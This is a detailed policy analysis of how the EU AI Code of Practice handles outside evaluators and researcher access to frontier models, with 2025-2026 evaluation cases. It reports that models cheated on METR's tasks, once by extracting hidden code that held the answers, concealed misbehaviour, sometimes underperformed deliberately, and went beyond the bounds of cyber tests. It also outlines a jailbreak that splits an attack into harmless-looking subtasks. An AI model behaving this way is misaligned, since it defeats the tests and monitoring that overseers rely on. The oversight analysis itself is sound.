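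Quick benchmarks can also miss a real change. A model may do no better on a short quiz but much better on a long task when the company gives it more computing time or lets many copies work together. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who propose deeper outside scrutiny of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers often make such changes without giving outsiders early access. They think regulators will need criteria like the Code's for products whose underlying model stays the same. The Code's last condition covers these changes in principle, but only if the company knows they could increase the risk.

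The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report if the model is similarly safe, and it can skip the six-monthly updates if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk. CSET criticised the limits on publication for reducing public scrutiny. Without a summary or an outside evaluation, people outside the company and the AI Office have little chance of noticing if the comparison is wrong.

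### One release, week by week

Suppose a company wants to release a new flagship model and has no outside evaluator for the risk of cyberattacks. The calendar below assumes that the company follows the Code's two examples of 20 business days. The two weeks for the contract and the one week for the decision are guesses, because the Code sets no time for either.

| Week | Business days | What happens |
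|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1–20 | The public call for evaluators is open |
| 5–6 | 21–30 | The company chooses an evaluator and agrees a contract |
| 7–10 | 31–50 | The evaluator tests the model |
| 11 | 51–55 | The company weighs the results and decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| 12 | 56 | The model goes on the market, and the Model Report is due |
| 15 | 71 | Last day for the full Model Report, if the company may delay it |

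A company can keep the delay to its release under eleven weeks by searching for an evaluator while it is still training the model, and it can skip the public call if it already works with a qualified evaluator. Testing is harder to start early because it needs something close to the finished model, so the unavoidable delay is probably about a month.

The deadline for confirming the Framework, which contains the company's risk limits, is the start of week 10, while the evaluator is still working. The company can still revise its Framework in week 11, so CSET was a little optimistic in taking such predefined limits to mean that companies can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a release.

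By release day the company owes the AI Office a Model Report with quite a lot about the outside evaluation:

- whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to release (Measure 7.2);
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, and the access and other resources that the evaluators received (Measure 7.3);
- any available reports by the evaluators, and why the company chose them (Measure 7.4).

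If the company may use the delay of up to 15 business days, though, it only has to submit an interim report on release day, with the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Measure 7.5 covers wider changes in the risk landscape, such as new training techniques. So on release day the AI Office might read that the company "took the evaluator's findings into account", and learn three weeks later that the evaluator had found a serious danger or had only had the model for three days. The office could reduce this problem by asking for the evaluators' reports before it accepts a delay, but the Code doesn't require it to.

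The full report may not contain the evaluator's own words either. The company has to include an evaluator's report only if one is available and existing confidentiality obligations permit it. Otherwise, the company still has to describe the relevant results, but the AI Office reads the company's account of them.

Suppose the same company uses the similarity exception. Its new flagship scores slightly higher than the last one on cyber benchmarks, and the company decides the gain is minor and doesn't materially increase the risk. It needs no search, contract or outside test, so it can release the model as soon as its own assessment is complete. In the Model Report, it must justify treating the old model as a safe reference and the new one as similarly safe. But because Measures 7.3 and 7.4 cover this justification, the company can submit this justification too three weeks after the release.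 If the old model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to put this right and can keep the new model on sale in the meantime, unless it finds the new model's risks unacceptable.

The company might instead run its public call and appoint nobody. It can then skip the four weeks of testing, which gives it a small incentive to let the search fail. It must explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions for this exception, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how large this allowance should be, and it doesn't require the company to continue the search after releasing the model.

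The wording is also loose. It covers companies that "fail to appoint" an evaluator, which seems to include companies whose good applicants turned down the fee or the secrecy clauses. The AI Office could check for this by asking who applied and what the company offered them, since Signatories must record key decisions in their risk assessments.

### Whether a paid evaluator is independent

The glossary defines an "independent external" person or body as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory", its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the Signatory's control, which contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies help to ensure.

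A sensible test of independence is whether the evaluator could afford to lose the company as a client. On a stricter reading, no evaluator paid by the company would count as independent, because anyone who takes a fee depends on it a little. That would leave only government bodies and organisations that refuse the company's money. I don't think the drafters can have meant this, because they wrote that companies "appoint" evaluators and mentioned contracts as a protection for independence.

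The Code gives no threshold for how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. This would be hard to apply to AI. An evaluator that split its work equally among five large developers would get 20% of its income from each, and few other companies make comparable models. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, and suggest that evaluators could also reduce their dependence by taking on other kinds of work.

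OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. This safeguard against obvious abuse is necessary, but it doesn't remove the main conflict of interest, because an evaluator may still hope for the next contract.

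Refusing payment doesn't fully solve the problem either. An evaluator that specialises in testing unreleased models depends on companies for continued access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can create pressure to avoid damaging findings. A charity that takes no money from developers could still lose most of its work if it upset two or three of them.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the present arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many risky mortgage securities received top ratings.

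The comparison is useful but imperfect. A bank needed the rating to sell its product, while an AI company doesn't need a pass mark from anyone to release a model under the Code, so it is under less pressure to shop around for a friendly evaluator. But leniency would be harder to detect in AI. Defaults eventually expose an inflated credit rating, whereas an evaluator that doesn't try very hard can give a dangerous model the same report that a careful evaluator would give a harmless one.

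Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Parts of this have precedents. American drug companies pay fees that fund the regulator's review of their products, and the UK's financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. Brundage and colleagues also mention regulator-run funds and payment by insurers, but they don't recommend a particular funding arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

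The EU probably could not compel companies to pay into such a fund without new legislation. But the AI Office could define financial dependence more precisely, require companies to disclose what they pay evaluators, or publish a list of evaluators that meet its standards. It has started work on this, inviting experts in June 2026 to a workshop on independence and qualification requirements for evaluators engaged by providers (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Signatories had by then spent almost a year after the Code's publication interpreting the definition for themselves.

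For now, the company chooses the evaluator and has to explain the choice "based on the qualification criteria". Those criteria cover expertise, security and confidentiality, but not independence. A company could therefore write a complete explanation without mentioning that it provides half the evaluator's income. This seems like an oversight, and it would be easy to fix.

### What happens to a bad result

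A bad result doesn't block a release by itself. The company must consider it when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, but it could adequately describe how it did so by saying that it considered the finding and disagreed.

A finding can still bind the company through its own rules. Suppose the company's Framework prohibits releasing a model that can break into a well-defended network unless certain safeguards are in place. If the outside evaluator shows that the model can do this, the company must add the safeguards or withhold the model. It could avoid this only by disputing the test, perhaps arguing that the network was unrealistic, or by changing the Framework. Either would leave a record that the AI Office could examine. An evaluator therefore has some influence when a clear result bears on a well-defined limit, but almost none when raising a general worry.

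The Code also gives evaluators no right to take their findings to the AI Office. The company may choose to have evaluators tell the office directly what access and resources they had, which makes it possible to compare their account with the company's, but this option doesn't cover the findings.

Contracts can restrict evaluators further. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to submit their work for written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI said its review was meant to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, and several evaluators have published critical work after going through it. An evaluator under such a contract can still reach its own conclusions, as the glossary requires, but it can't be sure it will be allowed to share them.

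### Testing the model without auditing the company

Even a perfectly independent evaluator could only partly establish whether a release is safe. Suppose it finds that a model without its safeguards can plan a serious cyberattack. The safety of the release then depends on whether the company's filters work and are switched on, who approved the release, whether staff objected, and whether someone quietly raised the limit the month before. A model evaluation does not cover all of these.

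Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole organisation for this reason. The auditors would compare the company's conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice, and would have access to decision logs, internal risk assessments and staff. They would also look at models the company uses internally but hasn't released.

The Code has two provisions that come closer to such an audit, both with weaker conditions:

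| | Model evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Assurance of risk management (Measure 8.1) | Security review (Appendix 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What outsiders examine** | What the model can do | Whether the company's risk processes are adequate | Whether its security measures work |
| **When the company needs outsiders** | By default, with two exceptions | "As appropriate" | If its own expertise is inadequate |
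| **Who gets the result** | The company, and the AI Office if a report is available and confidentiality permits | The company's board or a similar body | The company, and the AI Office on the same terms as for model evaluations |

The assurance in Measure 8.1 is the closest to an audit of the Framework, but a company can decide that internal assurance is enough. If it hires an outsider, the conclusions go to the board, and the Code doesn't require the company to send a copy to the AI Office. The condition for security reviews is also odd, because a company that overestimates its security team won't know that it needs a review. The company itself also checks each year whether it has followed its Framework.

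*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares the Code with Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, these audits start in 2028 and concern catastrophic risks. An auditor in Illinois could catch a company breaking its commitments, which an evaluator under the Code might never see. But a yearly audit might come months after a dangerous release. A developer that sells in both Illinois and the EU may be subject to both requirements.

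### The case for a limited duty

The best defence of the Code's modest requirements is that very few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to such safety testing employ only a few hundred people full-time. Many of these organisations specialise. Apollo Research, for example, works mainly on deception by models, and SecureBio on biological risks. A flagship model needs testing for at least four compulsory risks, so its developer may have to hire several evaluators at once, perhaps while its competitors seek the same ones. A strict independence rule would shrink the pool further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls the field relatively new and argues that outside assessment can complement a company's internal processes but not replace them.

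The shortage is a good reason to phase in any tougher rules on payment, but it doesn't justify making the company the only judge of whether its search was serious. The shortage may also help independence a little, because an evaluator with more requests than it can handle depends less on any one client.

Confidentiality is also a fair concern. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who tests models for several developers could accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. This risk justifies non-disclosure agreements and some control over what evaluators publish. It is a much weaker reason to keep their findings from the AI Office, since the AI Act already requires officials to protect confidential information.

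The security argument became stronger in 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, so a careless evaluator can cause the kind of harm that testing is meant to prevent. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks of deeper access, for instance by keeping the parameters on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. The incidents mainly support stricter security requirements for evaluators, though these would make qualified evaluators even harder to find.

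Proportionality clearly justifies some exemption for similar models. Sometimes an outside review of the developer's experiments would also be more useful than an outside test. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its very expensive experiments instead of repeating them, and it changed some of its methods in response. Such a review probably wouldn't satisfy Appendix 3.5, which requires the outsiders to conduct evaluations themselves.

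The similarity exception could keep most of its benefits if an outsider, rather than the company, ran the quick benchmarks used to decide whether a model is similar. A company could then no longer exempt itself from outside evaluation based only on its own scores. These benchmarks are light by design, so the extra work might take only days. Brundage and colleagues already recommend more automated third-party measurement of changes to AI systems, so that outsiders rely less on what companies report.

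## Researchers' access to models after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires companies to give outside researchers free access to a released model and not to punish them for what they find. Companies must also keep monitoring the model after release, but the Measure mostly leaves the method to them. It lists eleven examples, such as user feedback and bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws), which companies only have to take into account.

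### What researchers get

A company must provide "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to:

- the released version that is most capable with regard to the risk in question;
- its chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers), if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with its chains of thought if available.

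If the public version of a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a researcher can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or has it but was trained to refuse. She can find out by testing the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model that the company hasn't trained to refuse. If that version plans the attack competently, the public's safety depends on the safeguards, and she can return to the public version and try to break them. Access to chains of thought helps when a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI gave them to some of its commissioned testers and reported that they revealed such behavior, which might not have been visible otherwise.

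The company can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters. The Measure doesn't mention the activations and gradients that evaluators may get before release, and it gives no example of how much testing time is enough. It sets no deadline for answering an application, although the December 2024 draft suggested 30 days.

The company doesn't have to provide any of this for a risk on which the model is similarly safe to an older one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) is misleading because it describes the exemption as applying when "equivalently safe models are made available", but a company can't meet the duty for a new flagship by offering researchers some other, safer model. Before a release, a company can be excused if it finds no qualified evaluators, but that exception doesn't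 apply here.

Companies must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. The criteria, the security rules and the number of researchers may differ for each kind of access. This is sensible because a model without safeguards is much more dangerous if misused than one that anybody can already use.

### The ban on retaliation

A company may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. That would rule out a lawsuit, for example, or closing a researcher's account. The protection lasts as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

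1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it.
2. They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as they legally can.
3. They don't deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers public safety and security.
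4. They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain.
5. They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The company writes the procedure mentioned in the fifth condition, but the Code requires that procedure to bar the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A contract that kept all findings secret indefinitely would therefore break the Measure.

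The company may look at the researchers' results only to assess and reduce the model's systemic risk, and it may not train on their inputs or outputs without express permission. Before a release, by contrast, the company needs evaluators' permission even to store or analyse their inputs.

### From finding a flaw to publishing it

Suppose a university researcher with access under Measure 3.5 finds that a model refuses to help break into a corporate network when she asks outright, but helps if she splits the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. She reports this to the company on Monday 11 January 2027. Ignoring public holidays, the 30 business days end on 22 February. She can announce that she will publish on that date without breaking the fourth condition, because disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat. It would count as a threat if she demanded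 money to stay silent.

By February the company has fixed only part of the problem and asks her to wait until June. Whether it can insist depends on what she wants to publish. A general warning that splitting up the task gets past the safeguards probably gives attackers little information they couldn't guess. The exact prompts might materially increase the risk if they still work. She could reasonably publish the warning in February and hold back the prompts until the company has finished the fix. But the Measure sets no upper limit for an exceptional delay and doesn't say who settles a dispute about one. It also gives the company an awkward incentive to delay the fix, because the case for secrecy is strongest while the flaw remains.

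Suppose the company closes the researcher's account, arguing that she endangered public security by generating attack plans. This would be a poor reading of the third condition, since the Measure gives researchers access to a model without safeguards so that they can see what it will produce. But she would have to argue this with the company, because the Measure gives her no right of appeal. She could write to the AI Office, which can ask the company for an explanation but doesn't have to rule on her case.

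The public keeps using a released model while researchers study it. If a researcher's finding undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the company has to reassess the model and update its Model Report. The Measure doesn't require the company to forward her report to the AI Office, but officials can read her findings once she has published them. They can't count on seeing the findings of a contractor who tests a model before its release and needs the company's approval to publish.

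### The safe harbour proposals

The ban on retaliation resembles an earlier proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024). In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, they argued that AI companies' terms of service deterred honest research by prohibiting many of the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had found that the generator plagiarised existing images.

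This evidence doesn't show how common the problem was. The researchers drew it from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that their sample left out people the terms had deterred altogether.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). A few companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered conventional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal.

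| | Longpre and colleagues | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Anyone doing good-faith research within the rules | Evaluators with access under the Measure |
| **Who decides on access** | Preferably a trusted third party, such as a university | The company, using criteria it publishes |
| **If the company suspends an account** | Transparent appeal, and reinstatement if the research was in good faith | A breach if it is retaliation, but no appeal |
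| **Wait before publication** | An agreed period, usually 90 days | Normally 30 business days at most |
| **Versions of the model** | Released systems | Released versions and the one with the fewest safeguards |

The Code is more generous on timing and depth of access. The researcher in the example would have had to wait until 11 April under a 90-day rule. The five conditions are also better than a test of "good faith", because most of them concern what the researcher did, so a company can't remove her protection just by doubting her motives.

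The Measure's most serious omission is protection for researchers the company hasn't selected. It bans retaliation against "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those who received access under the Measure. On that reading, someone who found a flaw using an ordinary paid account wouldn't be covered. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection to depend on how people behave rather than who they are. They argued that this wouldn't protect malicious users, because they would break the rules.

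That argument works only for the public version of a model, which criminals can use anyway. With a version without safeguards, a malicious user could do damage before anyone reviewed their conduct. The Code could have limited selection to researchers who test the version without safeguards and protected everyone who tests the public one.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws and a system for passing reports on to everyone a flaw might affect. Measure 3.5 includes neither. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well defeat another's, but a researcher who wanted to warn five companies would have to follow five disclosure procedures, perhaps with five different publication dates.

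### How this differs from commissioned testing

Before a release, the company hires the evaluators and usually tells them which risk to examine. After release, independent researchers can spend months on questions they choose themselves, including ones the company didn't think to ask. Longpre and colleagues cite independent work showing that safeguards can fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove safeguards by fine-tuning a model through the company's own platform.

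Researchers who get access to a model only after its release can't find flaws in time to stop the release. The company can still add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, but by then customers depend on it and somebody may already have exploited the flaw. If the company has published the parameters, it can't recall the copies. Access after release is therefore a useful addition to testing before release but a poor replacement for it.

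Companies can control which questions researchers study, because their selection criteria can favour some topics over others. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to promise not to restrict research on the grounds that it went against their interests. The Code only requires the criteria to be "suitable", so a company with strong safeguards against biological weapons but weak ones against manipulation could plausibly favour research on biological weapons.

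Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers also often need a model that stays the same while they study it. The Measure doesn't guarantee this. A company could quietly fix a flaw it noticed in a researcher's results, which would help users but leave the researcher with a finding nobody could reproduce.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Little is public about how companies carry out this part of the Measure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how easily a company could describe it. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, wrote the document from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. In one sentence, the developer promises independent evaluators access to the most capable versions of its model, their reasoning, and the versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe.

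OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, contains no equivalent. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", possibly including independent evaluators, but it doesn't promise free access after release or give selection criteria. In September 2026, OpenAI's page of resources on the law, *EU AI Act*, didn't list an access programme for evaluators either. OpenAI may have made private arrangements, but the Measure requires it to publish the criteria, and an applicant would probably look in these two places first.

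OpenAI does have several programmes for outsiders, but none of them matches the Measure:

| Programme | What outsiders get | How it differs from Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Publicly available models only |
| Safety Bug Bounty | Rewards for reporting certain safety flaws | Excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) |
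| Bio Bounty | $25,000 for the first prompt that gets GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biosafety questions | Findings are secret |
| Safety Fellowship | A stipend, credits and mentoring | No access to internal systems |

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation or non-profit, and OpenAI assesses whether each proposal fits the programme's "objectives and research priorities". It reviews applications every three months and usually takes another four to six weeks to issue credits, so someone who just missed a review could wait more than four months. Researchers must still follow the usage policy, and anyone who loses an account over safety research has to appeal to OpenAI.

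The bounties are more restrictive. OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, and leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns such as the Bio Bounty. Under the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings, and OpenAI kept this agreement when it extended the bounty to GPT-5.6. There is good reason to keep prompts secret if they might help someone make a biological weapon. But if OpenAI counted this programme as access under Measure 3.5, it would have to let participants publish, normally within 30 business days. The Code lists bounties separately, as an optional way to monitor a model.

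Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes a programme that pays fellows a stipend. Because the money comes from OpenAI, fellows would struggle to meet the Code's definition of independence. Fellows in Anthropic's 2026 programme would have the same difficulty, since Anthropic pays them $3,850 a week in the United States. They mostly use public APIs and open models, on projects that fit Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic has also invited alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems behave as intended) to request API access by email. It asks them to send links to their work and two or three sentences about their plans, which are application requirements rather than selection criteria.

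None of this shows what Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI or xAI do, and Anthropic may have other arrangements for evaluators.

### Who decides what is adequate

The company initially decides what counts as an "adequate" number of researchers and "adequate" free access. The glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". The chapter asks readers to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which here is to find out whether a model's risks are still acceptable. For a flagship model, that should mean at least one specialist for each of the four risks that companies must assess, and preferably two so that one can check the other's work.

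By the same test, $1,000 would be inadequate for many projects. It could pay for many short questions, but probably not for repeated trials in which a model works for hours on a simulated cyberattack. Anthropic's Fellows each have about $15,000 a month for computing, so $1,000 would last a Fellow about two days.

Small companies can ask the AI Office for help in meeting the Measure. Large companies have a better argument for limiting how many researchers get access than for limiting their credits, since each additional person with access to a model without safeguards adds a security risk.

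The AI Office can overrule a company's view of what is adequate, but it may lack the facts to do so. The Model Report's sections on outside evaluators cover only those who test a model before release. METR thinks the Framework has to describe how a company will carry out Measure 3.5. If so, officials would see the plan, but not necessarily whether anyone got access. Further guidance may not help much either, because the European Commission planned its workshop on evaluators mainly around those whom providers engage, not researchers who apply with their own questions.

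Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand the missing information. It could ask each Signatory how many researchers applied, how many received the version with the fewest safeguards, and how long they waited. If it published the answers, rejected applicants could check them against their own experience.

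## What outside evaluators have been able to do in 2025 and 2026

Companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so they may have met the duty to use outside evaluators through tests that few other people know about. The public evidence comes mostly from system cards (the safety documents companies publish with a new model) and from the evaluators themselves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists four model evaluations that METR carried out in partnership with developers since the Article 55 duties began to apply in August 2025. Three were of OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol) and one was of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The list includes no models from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI or xAI, although other evaluators may have tested those.

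METR specialises in testing what models can do on their own, which is mainly relevant to the risk of humans losing control of a model. These four evaluations therefore provide little evidence about the other three compulsory risks.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties took effect. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. The checklist is useful only if the company answers it honestly, but the written reasoning gave METR some independent evidence.

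OpenAI gave METR considerable access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) tested the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and saw the model's raw reasoning. It also received information about incidents inside OpenAI and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

This is fairly good access by the standard of Appendix 3.4, which lists both written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards. But METR worked through an API and didn't report having access to activations, gradients or fine-tuning. It also didn't state how long it had, so readers can't compare its testing time with the Code's example of 20 business days.

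METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon": the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

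| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement.

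METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its answer to the most important question depended partly on the company's own results. To its credit, METR was open about this and did not publish the figure of 11.3 hours alone. But outside tests under the Code are meant to check the company's results, which they can't do if they depend on those results.

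METR also reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed such incidents, but warned that later models might get better at hiding them. Checking for that would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test. METR mentions no change to the release, and its conclusions gave OpenAI little reason to make one.

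### Ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before its release in September 2026. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days, half the 20 the Code gives as an example. It ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR called this evaluation preliminary and didn't try to assess the model's alignment.

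None of this proves a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have covered the same risk. But a company that relied on this test alone would have a weak case, because METR examined only the model's capability, which doesn't show whether the model is harmless or inclined to deceive its developer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR had looked at whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but said that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic's sentence about external testing is accurate, but a reader could easily take it as a stronger endorsement than METR had given.

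Anthropic released the model on 22 September, the same day METR published its summary. The outside findings supported the company's decision, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither case shows what a company would do if an evaluator found an unacceptable risk just before a launch.

### A blind test of Gemini

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, tested Gemini without showing Google the questions.

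Google and AVERI first approved the code for the test. The hardware then produced a cryptographic proof that it was running that code, a technique called attestation. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model parameters entered a protected part of Google's computers only after this step. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, and it never saw the parameters.

Appendix 3.5 forbids companies from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Evaluators normally have to trust the company to obey, but AVERI could rely on the hardware. The method also weakens the argument that outside testing necessarily endangers trade secrets.

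But protecting an evaluator's questions doesn't make the results public. AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, so the public can't tell whether Gemini did well or whether the result affected a release.

### Reviews the Code doesn't require

Evaluators also did useful work in 2026 besides testing models before release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent a month assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Appendix 3.5 probably didn't require them to, and Meta had refused to sign the Code, so companies evidently have reasons other than the Code to let evaluators in.

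METR also sent a staff member to spend three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. According to METR, one or two people working inside each company for about 15 business days found new, specific vulnerabilities that the company could fix. This suggests that the kind of access an evaluator gets can matter as much as the number of days.

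Reviewing a company's reasoning can be valuable too. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports arguing that the risks from its models are acceptable. In its February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly framed questions, and it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

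The review came too late to affect the release, but METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. The March 2025 draft of the Code would have required this kind of outside review, but the final text does not. An outsider who had only run tests on Opus 4.6 could have missed the survey's faults.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR finished its most ambitious project of this kind, an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR studied the pace of research instead of testing a particular model before release, so the project was not a model evaluation under the Code, and Appendix 3.5 did not oblige Anthropic to allow it.

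The access was much broader than in a normal evaluation. According to METR's report, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR received data on several stages of training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

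METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that qualification in its opening, which said the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The qualification matters because progress on messier work may be slower. The figure is also very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies.

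This put METR partly at odds with Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

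Most readers would want to know how close a speed-up of 1.97 was to two, not only that it was lower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

It's harder to say whether METR also contradicted the Opus 5.5 system card. Anthropic had denied a sustained doubling due to AI, while METR estimated that the total acceleration from all causes was by a factor of about two. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the extra speed to AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.8 from AI alone, so Anthropic's statement could still be true. But with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, nobody could be very confident whether the company was above or below a factor of two.

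On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's findings changed the company's mind.

### More access, less publication

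The main weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that outsiders can't check most of it. According to the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers advance faster.

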